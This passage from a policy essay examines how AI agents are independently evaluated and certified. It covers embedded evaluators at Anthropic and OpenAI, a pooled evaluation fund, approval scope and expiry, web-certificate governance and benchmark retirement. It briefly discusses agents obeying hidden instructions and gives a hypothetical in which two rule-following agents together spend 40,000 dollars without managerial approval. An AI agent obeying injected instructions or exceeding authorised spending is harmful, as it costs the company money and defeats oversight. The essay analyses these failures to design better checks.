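In October 2026 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) joined AIUC in offering an assessment that combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, an examination of a company's general security controls under the AICPA's rules. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the two organisations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents.

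Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the partnership a promising step but adds that better methods can't guarantee credible results if the assessors lack independence. She runs Schellman, which sells these assessments, so she has an interest both in the partnership and in strict rules about who may compete with her firm. The partnership brings in accountants who already have professional duties and whose work is already reviewed. But pairing the two assessments doesn't by itself relieve AIUC of any of its five jobs. An outside body could take over accrediting auditors without much disruption, and AIUC could keep its insurance business.

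### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to that of employees. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said the evaluators should have "editorial independence".

The main argument for this arrangement is that it gives evaluators more access. Outside evaluators have usually tested a model through an external interface before its release. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, point out that the risks also depend on how developers use and control their models internally. They want evaluators to examine, at a minimum, how the company monitors the agents it uses internally, what those agents are allowed to do, and whether the models are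 aligned, meaning they pursue the goals their developers intended. The assessment would be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear procedure for raising urgent concerns.

Reuters reported, citing people familiar with the talks, that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, and worried that evaluators might reveal trade secrets or take them to a competitor. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said that it normally redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

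On 15 October Anthropic announced the terms of its arrangement with METR, an outside evaluator. Six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

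Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

| Tier | What evaluators can see | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| First, which includes the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio | Information for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Second | More information | Their findings without approval, subject to redactions they can publicly challenge |
| Third, which includes METR | Roughly what an employee can see | Much the same as in the second tier |

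METR's terms are better than a contract that lets the company block publication. If Anthropic removed a paragraph about an incident, METR could at least tell readers that it considered the paragraph important. Regulators or journalists could then ask Anthropic about it.

Anthropic still chooses the evaluators and assigns their tiers. It has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after SecureBio finishes its current review. Starting new evaluators on a small task is sensible, since they may mishandle secrets or misunderstand the systems. But SecureBio now knows that Anthropic will read its report before deciding whether to grant the extra access and rights. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic accepts that evaluators shouldn't own shares in it or depend on it financially. They can still depend on it for access, which may be worth more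 than a fee to a small non-profit.

Measures that protect trade secrets can also make evaluators less independent. Reuters reported that the companies had discussed having their own employees observe the evaluators at work. Staff would probably say less to an evaluator if a colleague were watching, and METR has asked developers to allow private interviews. Another proposal would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would make leaks less likely, but the evaluators would depend more on a single company and be less able to compare its practices with a competitor's.

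Evaluators who share an office with the people they assess may also come to adopt their views. Duflo and colleagues mention research by Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors can't remain impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat results are somewhat encouraging, because auditors became more honest when their incentives changed, but those auditors spent about three days a year at each plant. An evaluator who spends months at Anthropic is in a position closer to that of the Boeing employees who checked the 737 MAX for the FAA, although METR pays its own staff and Anthropic can't promote or dismiss them.

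Kalkar and colleagues object to the whole arrangement because it relies on the goodwill of a few companies. No law requires Anthropic to keep METR in its offices after a damaging report. But embedded evaluators can learn things that a more independent outsider would never see. The arrangement would be stronger if someone other than the company chose the evaluators and could stop the company from removing them.

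### A pooled fund with assigned evaluators

Kalkar and colleagues propose to take both the choice and the payment away from the company. A law would require companies to pay an evaluation fee into a common fund, with higher fees for those that need more work. Their proposal divides the remaining jobs as follows:

1. An oversight body decides which organisations qualify as IVOs.
2. A separately governed fund administrator collects the money and announces each assessment that needs doing.
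3. IVOs bid by submitting a plan that states the question, the version of the system, the methods and the evidence they need.
4. A committee rejects plans that are technically inadequate or insecure, and compares the prices of the rest. If several IVOs qualify, it chooses by rotation or open competition.
5. The administrator pays the IVO as it completes agreed stages of the work. It pays nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more faults.

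The company could object to an IVO that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but couldn't choose a replacement. The fund would also keep a reserve for repeating disputed assessments and investigating incidents, and neither the companies nor the original evaluators could block its use.

Companies in other industries already pay for their own oversight. Since 1992, drug companies in the United States have paid fees that fund the government's review of their products. Public companies fund the PCAOB, which inspects their auditors. By contrast, Meta set up a trust with 130 million dollars to fund the board that hears appeals against its decisions about users' posts. The trust means Meta doesn't pay board members directly, but the board still relies on Meta to add more money. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore require companies to pay.

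In the Gujarat scheme, a lottery assigned the auditors, so lobbying could not affect the choice. The fund instead relies on a committee, which can match an IVO's skills to the task. That matters more for checking AI than for measuring dust, but IVOs and companies will both try to influence the committee. The committee could combine the two approaches by drawing lots among the IVOs whose plans it considers good enough.

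The Gujarat scheme also paid more for accurate work. Kalkar and colleagues propose paying IVOs for competently following their approved plans, and using later quality reviews to decide who gets more work. This avoids rewarding evaluators who exaggerate faults. But an IVO could be paid in full for perfectly following a mediocre plan, so the quality of the checking depends almost entirely on how demanding the committee and the quality reviews are.

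Kalkar and colleagues do not estimate the total cost. As a rough illustration, suppose ten large developers each need two assessments a year, at 1 million dollars per assessment. That price is the low end of what Brundage and colleagues expect for a moderately thorough audit. The assessments would cost 20 million dollars a year in total. If the reserve, research on methods, public reports and administration added 30%, each developer would pay 2.6 million dollars a year, or about 0.5% of revenue for a company with 500 million dollars in revenue.

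The proposal's other drawbacks are harder to put in dollars. Most of the bodies it needs, such as the fund administrator, don't exist yet. An assigned IVO may take months to understand a system that the company's usual evaluator already knows. A committee that prefers familiar methods could also keep out a better one, whereas under a regulatory market a company could hire the firm that invented it. Because one administrator would distribute all the work, a company or government that captured it would influence every assessment.

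Kalkar and colleagues also have a stake in the outcome. One of them, Rumman Chowdhury, runs Humane Intelligence, which evaluates AI systems and could receive work from such a fund. The results from Gujarat support their criticism of company-chosen evaluators, but their stake is a reason to choose people who won't bid for the work to design the committee.

For less advanced agents, a bank could copy much of the Gujarat scheme without waiting for a law. It could charge the same fee to every company that wants to connect a purchasing agent, draw an auditor at random from a list, and pay the auditor itself. A second auditor could recheck one agent in five against the bank's own payment records. The bank's own interests might make it too strict with companies that bring it little business. But it would lose money if the auditors were careless, so it has a better reason than the company to choose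 careful ones.

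## What an approval covers and when it ends

Suppose a bank has an auditor test a company's purchasing agent in March, and the agent passes. In April the company switches to a newer model. In May it adds another way to pay, and in June the agent starts negotiating with a seller's agent instead of reading the seller's web pages. The bank still has the March certificate, but whether it covers the agent in June depends on exactly what the auditor approved.

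### What an approval should name

The scope of an approval is the set of conditions under which the result holds. For an agent, it has at least six parts:

- **Model version:** the exact version, since a developer may change the model behind a product name
- **Tools:** everything the agent can use to read, write, order or pay
- **Permissions:** what it may do alone and what needs a manager
- **Users:** who may give it instructions
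- **Setting:** the sellers, languages, countries and other software it deals with
- **Date:** when the auditor tested it and when the approval expires

Kalkar and colleagues also want a record of what the evaluator left out and how that limits the conclusion. They would apply each finding to a defined service or decision process, never to a developer, model family or brand in general. If one of a company's agents passed, the company couldn't advertise that "our agents are certified."

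Tuan and Sanyal propose a certificate whose signature covers the agent's code, its model version and the version of the machine-readable regulations the tests are based on. Changing any of the three would invalidate the certificate, so a new law could end an approval even if the agent stayed the same. They would also require more test scenarios and a higher pass mark for agents with more autonomy, so repeating the March test would not be enough if the company let its agent pay without asking a manager.

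These are design requirements, and nobody has shown that they work in practice. One is that the tests cover at least 95% of the applicable rules, and nothing in Tuan and Sanyal's own pilot met it.

### Changing one part at a time

Cancelling the whole approval after every change is simple but wasteful, because different claims depend on different parts of the agent. Suppose the bank's own software enforces the 5,000-dollar limit:

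| Claim | New model | New payment tool | Second agent to negotiate with |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment above 5,000 dollars without approval | Still holds | Fails if the tool bypasses the bank's software | Holds for each payment, but total spending may rise |
| The company authorised this agent | Holds if the credential doesn't name the model | Needs a new permission | Says nothing about the other agent |
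| The agent obeys fewer than 1% of hidden instructions | Needs a new test | Needs a test of instructions that arrive through the tool | Needs a test of instructions in the other agent's messages |

The new model leaves the spending limit intact, even though it looks like the biggest change. The new payment tool could be a prepaid card that takes five minutes to set up. Card payments don't go through the bank's software, so with the card the agent can spend 8,000 dollars without anyone's approval, even though its model and instructions are the same as in March.

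A better model can also make new mistakes. If the old model handled 990 of 1,000 test orders correctly and the new one handles 995, the new model's five failures may still all be orders that the old one got right, such as those from the company's largest supplier. An auditor who compares only the totals will miss these new failures.

### Why two approved agents may be unsafe together

Engineers often check parts separately and then use the assume-guarantee rule to reason about the combination. For example, a kettle's manufacturer guarantees the kettle won't overheat, assuming the socket supplies 230 volts. The electricity company guarantees 230 volts whatever people plug in. Engineers can then conclude, without testing the two together, that the kettle won't overheat in that socket.

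In general, if one part guarantees A in any surroundings, and another guarantees G whenever A is true, the two together guarantee G. The rule needs extra conditions when each part relies on the other, because two people can both truthfully promise "I'll behave if you do" while neither behaves.

The rule works only if each guarantee covers everything the assumption allows. Tuan and Sanyal point out that established methods for checking systems of several agents assume a well-defined transition function, a rule that gives the possible next steps for every situation and input. No one can write down such a function for agents built on language models. Another agent may therefore write messages unlike any a laboratory has tested.

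A failure rate measured per message can also understate the risk when agents exchange many messages. If each message from a seller's agent had an independent 1% chance of misleading the purchasing agent, 50 messages would mislead it at least once in about 39% of negotiations (1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 0.39).

Agents can cause harm together even if each follows its rules. Suppose the company approves a second agent that may negotiate contracts but can't pay. This agent agrees to ten monthly deliveries at 4,000 dollars each, because the seller offers a discount for a long contract. The purchasing agent pays each invoice, and every payment is below its limit. After ten months, the company has spent 40,000 dollars without a manager's approval. The people who approved the purchasing agent assumed that each order would be a separate decision, but nobody wrote that down.

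Ghoroghi argues that even if each agent is safe by itself, it remains unclear who is accountable for a harmful outcome that no single agent chose. In his view, AI regulation aimed at individual systems doesn't yet address harms from several compliant agents that share infrastructure. He is writing about buildings and has no experimental evidence of how often such harms occur.

Testing every combination of agents quickly becomes impractical. Ten agents form 45 pairs. If each agent changes six times a year and must be retested with the other nine after every change, the company needs 540 tests a year for pairs alone.

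The company can avoid some of this work by putting the guarantee in ordinary software. If the bank blocks payments beyond $20,000 a month, that limit holds whatever the agents write to each other. The assume-guarantee rule works here because engineers can list everything the bank's software will do. The rule doesn't help with claims about judgement, such as whether the agents got a fair price.

### How the web approves methods

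Website certification has had to deal with outdated approvals for years. When someone visits a bank's website, the browser checks a certificate that links the site's domain name to a public key. Organisations called certification authorities issue these certificates after checking that the applicant controls the domain. According to Google's *HTTPS certificate industry phasing out less secure domain validation methods*, the issuer typically gives the applicant a random value to put in a particular place, such as the domain's public DNS record, and then looks for it there. Without such a check, an attacker could get a certificate for the bank's domain and impersonate the bank.

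The CA/Browser Forum maintains a closed list of acceptable checks. Its voting members are certificate issuers and "certificate consumers", which are mainly browser makers. Under the CA/Browser Forum's *Bylaws*, it is a voluntary group without regulatory powers, and it changes its rules as follows:

1. A member proposes a ballot, and two other members endorse it.
2. Members discuss the text for at least seven days.
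3. They vote on a public mailing list over the next seven days.
4. The ballot passes if at least two thirds of the issuers' votes and 50% plus one of the consumers' votes are in favour. Abstentions don't count.
5. Members then have at least 30 days to declare any patents that the new text might require people to use.

Either side, issuers or browser makers, can therefore block a change. If 27 issuers vote, ten of them can defeat a proposal that every browser maker supports. Website owners and visitors have no vote, although they can read the debate.

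### How the Forum withdraws a method

Issuers could once use "any other method" if they argued that it was at least as secure as a listed one, according to DigiCert (2018), itself an issuer. In August 2016, a ballot of the CA/Browser Forum (2016) required them to use at least one of the listed methods.

Some methods on the list were weak too. One accepted a lawyer's letter stating that the applicant owned the domain, though DigiCert considered lawyers generally unqualified to judge this. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot 218* (2018), proposed by a DigiCert employee, removed this method and another because an issuer could complete either using only the applicant's own assertions. A careful issuer has a commercial reason to support such a ballot, because it may lose customers to competitors with easier checks.

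In 2024, researchers at the security company watchTowr showed that attackers could exploit WHOIS, the public directory of domain owners, to get fraudulent certificates. Certificate issuers had been using contact details from WHOIS to ask domain owners for confirmation. In *Discussion Period Begins*, Dickson (2024) proposed on behalf of Google's Chrome team to ban this practice from 1 November 2024. The version that passed, the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC080v3* (2024), tightened the lookups from January 2025 but allowed the practice until July 2025. This gave issuers and website owners time to change their systems, but a method with a publicly known weakness remained acceptable for several more months.

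The next round, CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC-090* (2025), removed eight methods before anyone had demonstrated a comparable attack on each of them. Most relied on email or telephone calls. The proposers argued that access to an inbox doesn't prove control of a domain, and that an attacker could hijack the mail server. They added that audits of issuers don't "meaningfully or completely" evaluate the security of these services. An issuer could therefore follow an approved method, pass its audit and still give a certificate to an attacker.

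| Ballot | Methods withdrawn | Issuers' votes | Browsers' votes | End of use for new certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2018 | 2 | 14 to 4, with 4 abstentions | 5 to 0 | August 2018 |
| November 2024 | 2 | 23 to 0, with 1 abstention | 3 to 0 | July 2025 |
| November 2025 | 8 | 27 to 0 | 3 to 0 | March 2026 to March 2028 |

The 2018 ballot would have failed if the four issuers that abstained had voted against it, because only 64% would then have been in favour.

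The 2018 and 2024 ballots also stopped issuers from reusing old checks. An issuer that had accepted a lawyer's letter in 2017 could not use it for a new certificate after the deadline. A body that withdraws a test for AI agents would need a similar rule, or companies could keep renewing approvals using the old results.

### When browsers stop trusting an issuer

Browser makers can also withdraw their trust from an issuer. They did so in three well-known cases:

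| Issuer | What went wrong | What browsers did | What happened to the business |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar, 2011 | Intruders issued more than 500 false certificates, including one that someone used to spy on Google users in Iran | Removed trust within days of the attack becoming public | Went bankrupt within a month |
| Symantec, 2017–2018 | Google said partners had issued at least 30,000 certificates without proper supervision, which Symantec disputed | Removed trust in stages, ending in late 2018 | Sold the business to DigiCert |
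| Entrust, 2024 | Google cited years of rule violations and broken promises to improve | Rejected new certificates but accepted older ones until they expired | Sold the business to Sectigo |

DigiNotar was small enough for browsers to cut off almost immediately, although Dutch government websites depended on it. Symantec was one of the largest certificate issuers in the world, so rejecting all its certificates overnight would have caused security warnings on a large share of the web. An AI checker could become difficult to remove for the same reason if thousands of companies relied on its approvals.

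Forum membership did not protect these companies. Entrust voted on the WHOIS ballot in November 2024, days before Chrome stopped trusting its new certificates.

The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* state that they are not mandatory "unless and until" browser makers and similar software suppliers adopt and enforce them. In 2019 most issuers voted against a proposal to cut the maximum life of a certificate from 825 days to 398, and it failed. Apple then announced that its software would reject certificates issued from September 2020 onward if they lasted longer than 398 days. In July 2020 the Forum passed a ballot called "Browser Alignment", which changed its rules to match.

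Browser makers have this power because there are only a few major browsers, and each checks certificates automatically when someone opens a site. A website that loses its certificate loses most of its visitors. Its owner can get a replacement from another issuer at little or no cost, so browser makers can reject an issuer without closing the sites that used it.

### Who could refuse an AI agent

No company has this position for AI agents. A bank can refuse a payment, but it can't stop an agent from emailing confidential prices to a competitor. A marketplace can close an agent's account, but only on its own site. A model developer can cut off access to its models, but the company using the agent may switch to another developer or run an open model on its own computers.

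Some of these gatekeepers also have a reason to refuse good agents. A marketplace, for example, earns money from advertisements that a price-comparing agent may ignore. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, ask who should decide whether people may use agents in their own online accounts. In their economic model, users and developers invest too little if the platform can refuse any agent, because it can shut them out after they have paid for the work. If users can bring any agent, developers invest too little in safety, because other people bear some of the harm.

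Zhang and Xu propose a compromise in which a platform could not refuse a certified agent merely because it was automated, but could refuse an uncertified one. Certification would require evidence that, among other things, the user had authorised the agent and could withdraw that permission, others could audit its actions, and it kept to limits on how often it used the site.

Withdrawing a certificate would then have some force, since the agent would lose its protected access. But the platform wouldn't have to refuse the agent, whereas a browser blocks or warns about a bad certificate by default. Zhang and Xu support their proposal with mathematics and illustrative simulations, so it remains untested on real platforms. Someone would also still have to decide which tests a certified agent must pass.

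### When an AI test stops working

AI developers have started to retire tests, but with much less procedure than the Forum. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from open-source software. A model tries to fix each one, and automatic tests check whether the fix works. OpenAI published this version in 2024 after software developers screened the problems, and it became a standard way to compare coding models.

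In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. It had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or 16% of the benchmark, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. It recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later in 2026 it audited that benchmark and found errors there too.

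SWE-bench Verified understates a model's ability where its tests are faulty and overstates it where the model has already seen the answers. A buyer can't correct a score of 80% without knowing how large each effect was for that model.

OpenAI alone decided to stop using the benchmark, although its own models competed on it. Competitors had no vote, and anyone who had written a minimum score into a contract got no transition period or equivalent score on another benchmark. The old scores remained in published comparisons. The decision was probably right, and outsiders can check OpenAI's claims about particular faulty tests. But a governance body that relied on such a benchmark would need to know which approvals depended on it. An approval should therefore name the benchmark and its version as well as the agent.

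### Expiry dates, retests and monitoring

Formal standards change too slowly to solve this problem by themselves. An ISO standard usually takes about three years to develop, and aviation's standard for machine learning has taken about seven so far. Between February and September 2026, Anthropic released four successors to Claude Opus 4.6, or about one every two months. At that pace, a committee that took three years to write a test would finish about 18 models later.

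The Forum was much faster with WHOIS, taking 52 days from the first proposal to the end of the vote. That job was easier because its list already included better methods. Removing a bad test for AI agents may take weeks, but if no better test exists yet, inventing one can take years.

An expiry date is the simplest protection against outdated approvals. Under the EU's AI Act, certificates from notified bodies can last up to four years for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and up to five for products that other EU laws cover. In the United States, the FRONTIER AI Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require very large developers to undergo an assessment every six months. If the purchasing agent gets a new model every two months, even a one-year approval will outlast the assessed model by ten months.

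The maximum lifetime of a web certificate has been 200 days since March 2026, and will fall to 100 days in 2027 and 47 days in 2029. From 2029, an issuer will be able to reuse a check of the domain for only ten days. Such frequent checks are practical because software can do them in seconds. A full audit is much more expensive to repeat. At 300,000 dollars each, the low end of Brundage and colleagues' estimate for their simplest audit, six audits a year would cost 1.8 million dollars.

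Frequent testing also makes a safe agent more likely to fail at some point. If a test wrongly fails a safe agent 5% of the time and the company repeats it every month, the agent has a 46% chance of failing at least once in a year (1 − 0.95^12 ≈ 0.46). The bank should confirm a failure with a second test before it cancels the approval, unless the first test revealed something dangerous.

A retest trigger avoids unnecessary tests by requiring one only after a relevant change. Under the AI Act, high-risk systems need a new assessment after a "substantial modification". A provider can describe some future changes and have them assessed with the original system. The US Food and Drug Administration similarly approves plans in which makers of AI medical devices specify future changes and how they will test them. A company with such a plan could update its agent's model whenever the new version passed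 the agreed tests.

A retest trigger works only if someone notices the change. Software can detect a new tool or model version, as long as the company doesn't control the only record. But an agent may also become unsafe without changing, for example if attackers find a new kind of hidden instruction. A public report of a successful attack should therefore also trigger a retest of similar agents, much as watchTowr's research led the Forum to reconsider WHOIS.

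Changes in verification methods should also affect whether the checkers keep their own approval. A bill introduced in Ohio in December 2025 would let the state revoke an independent verification organisation's licence if its methods became obsolete.

Continuous monitoring can find problems that nobody thought to test for. Kalkar and colleagues want verification to continue after deployment, using incidents and evidence from real use, because one-off checks go out of date. But monitoring achieves little unless someone is required to act on the results. The bank could agree in advance to lower the agent's limit to 500 dollars after one confirmed payment to a fraudster, and to suspend the agent after two.

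These remedies work best when each claim has its own timetable. The bank can check the agent's credentials and its 5,000-dollar limit automatically every day. It can repeat the attack tests after a new model, tool or type of attack, and at least every quarter, as under AIUC-1. A yearly audit is probably enough for things that change more slowly, such as whether managers review the payment log. A certificate with one expiry date would either cost too much to renew or be out of date for some of these claims.

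### Recognition in another country

An approval may also apply only in some countries. Under a mutual recognition agreement, governments accept certain checks carried out in each other's countries. Under most of these agreements, each country keeps its own rules, but a laboratory in the exporting country can test a product against the importing country's requirements, and the importing country accepts the result. A company that sells its purchasing agent in ten countries with different rules may still need ten sets of tests, but one laboratory could carry them all out.

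Some agreements go further and let a product that is legal in one country be sold in the other. Australia and New Zealand do this for many goods. The company would then need only one set of tests, but each government would have to accept the other's judgement about how much risk is tolerable.

Even the more limited kind of agreement takes a lot of preparation. The governments have to specify which products and requirements it covers. Each designates competent checkers and gives the other enough evidence to trust them, often through accreditation. They also need ways to challenge a checker, share information about failures and stop accepting results.

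Regulators can take decades to trust each other's inspections, even in a field with established rules, such as medicine manufacturing. The United States and the European Union signed a mutual recognition agreement in 1998 that was meant to cover inspections of medicine factories. That part didn't work as planned, and they revised it in 2017. The Food and Drug Administration then assessed each EU country's inspectors and recognised the last of them in July 2019.

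The AI Act allows checkers from outside the EU to do the work of notified bodies if their country has an agreement with the EU and they meet equivalent requirements. For a purchasing agent, the bigger obstacle is the lack of an agreed test. Singapore's framework, for example, sets no pass mark for hidden instructions, so a Californian laboratory can't test an agent against one. A bank in Singapore can still choose to accept the laboratory's result, but it will have to read the report and judge the method itself.

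The result also may not apply in the new setting, even if the laboratory is recognised. An agent that resists hidden instructions on English product pages may obey them in Malay, and the bank can't tell from the laboratory's accreditation whether it will. The bank could accept the Californian evidence on the payment limit and pay for a smaller local test of how the agent behaves with local sellers.
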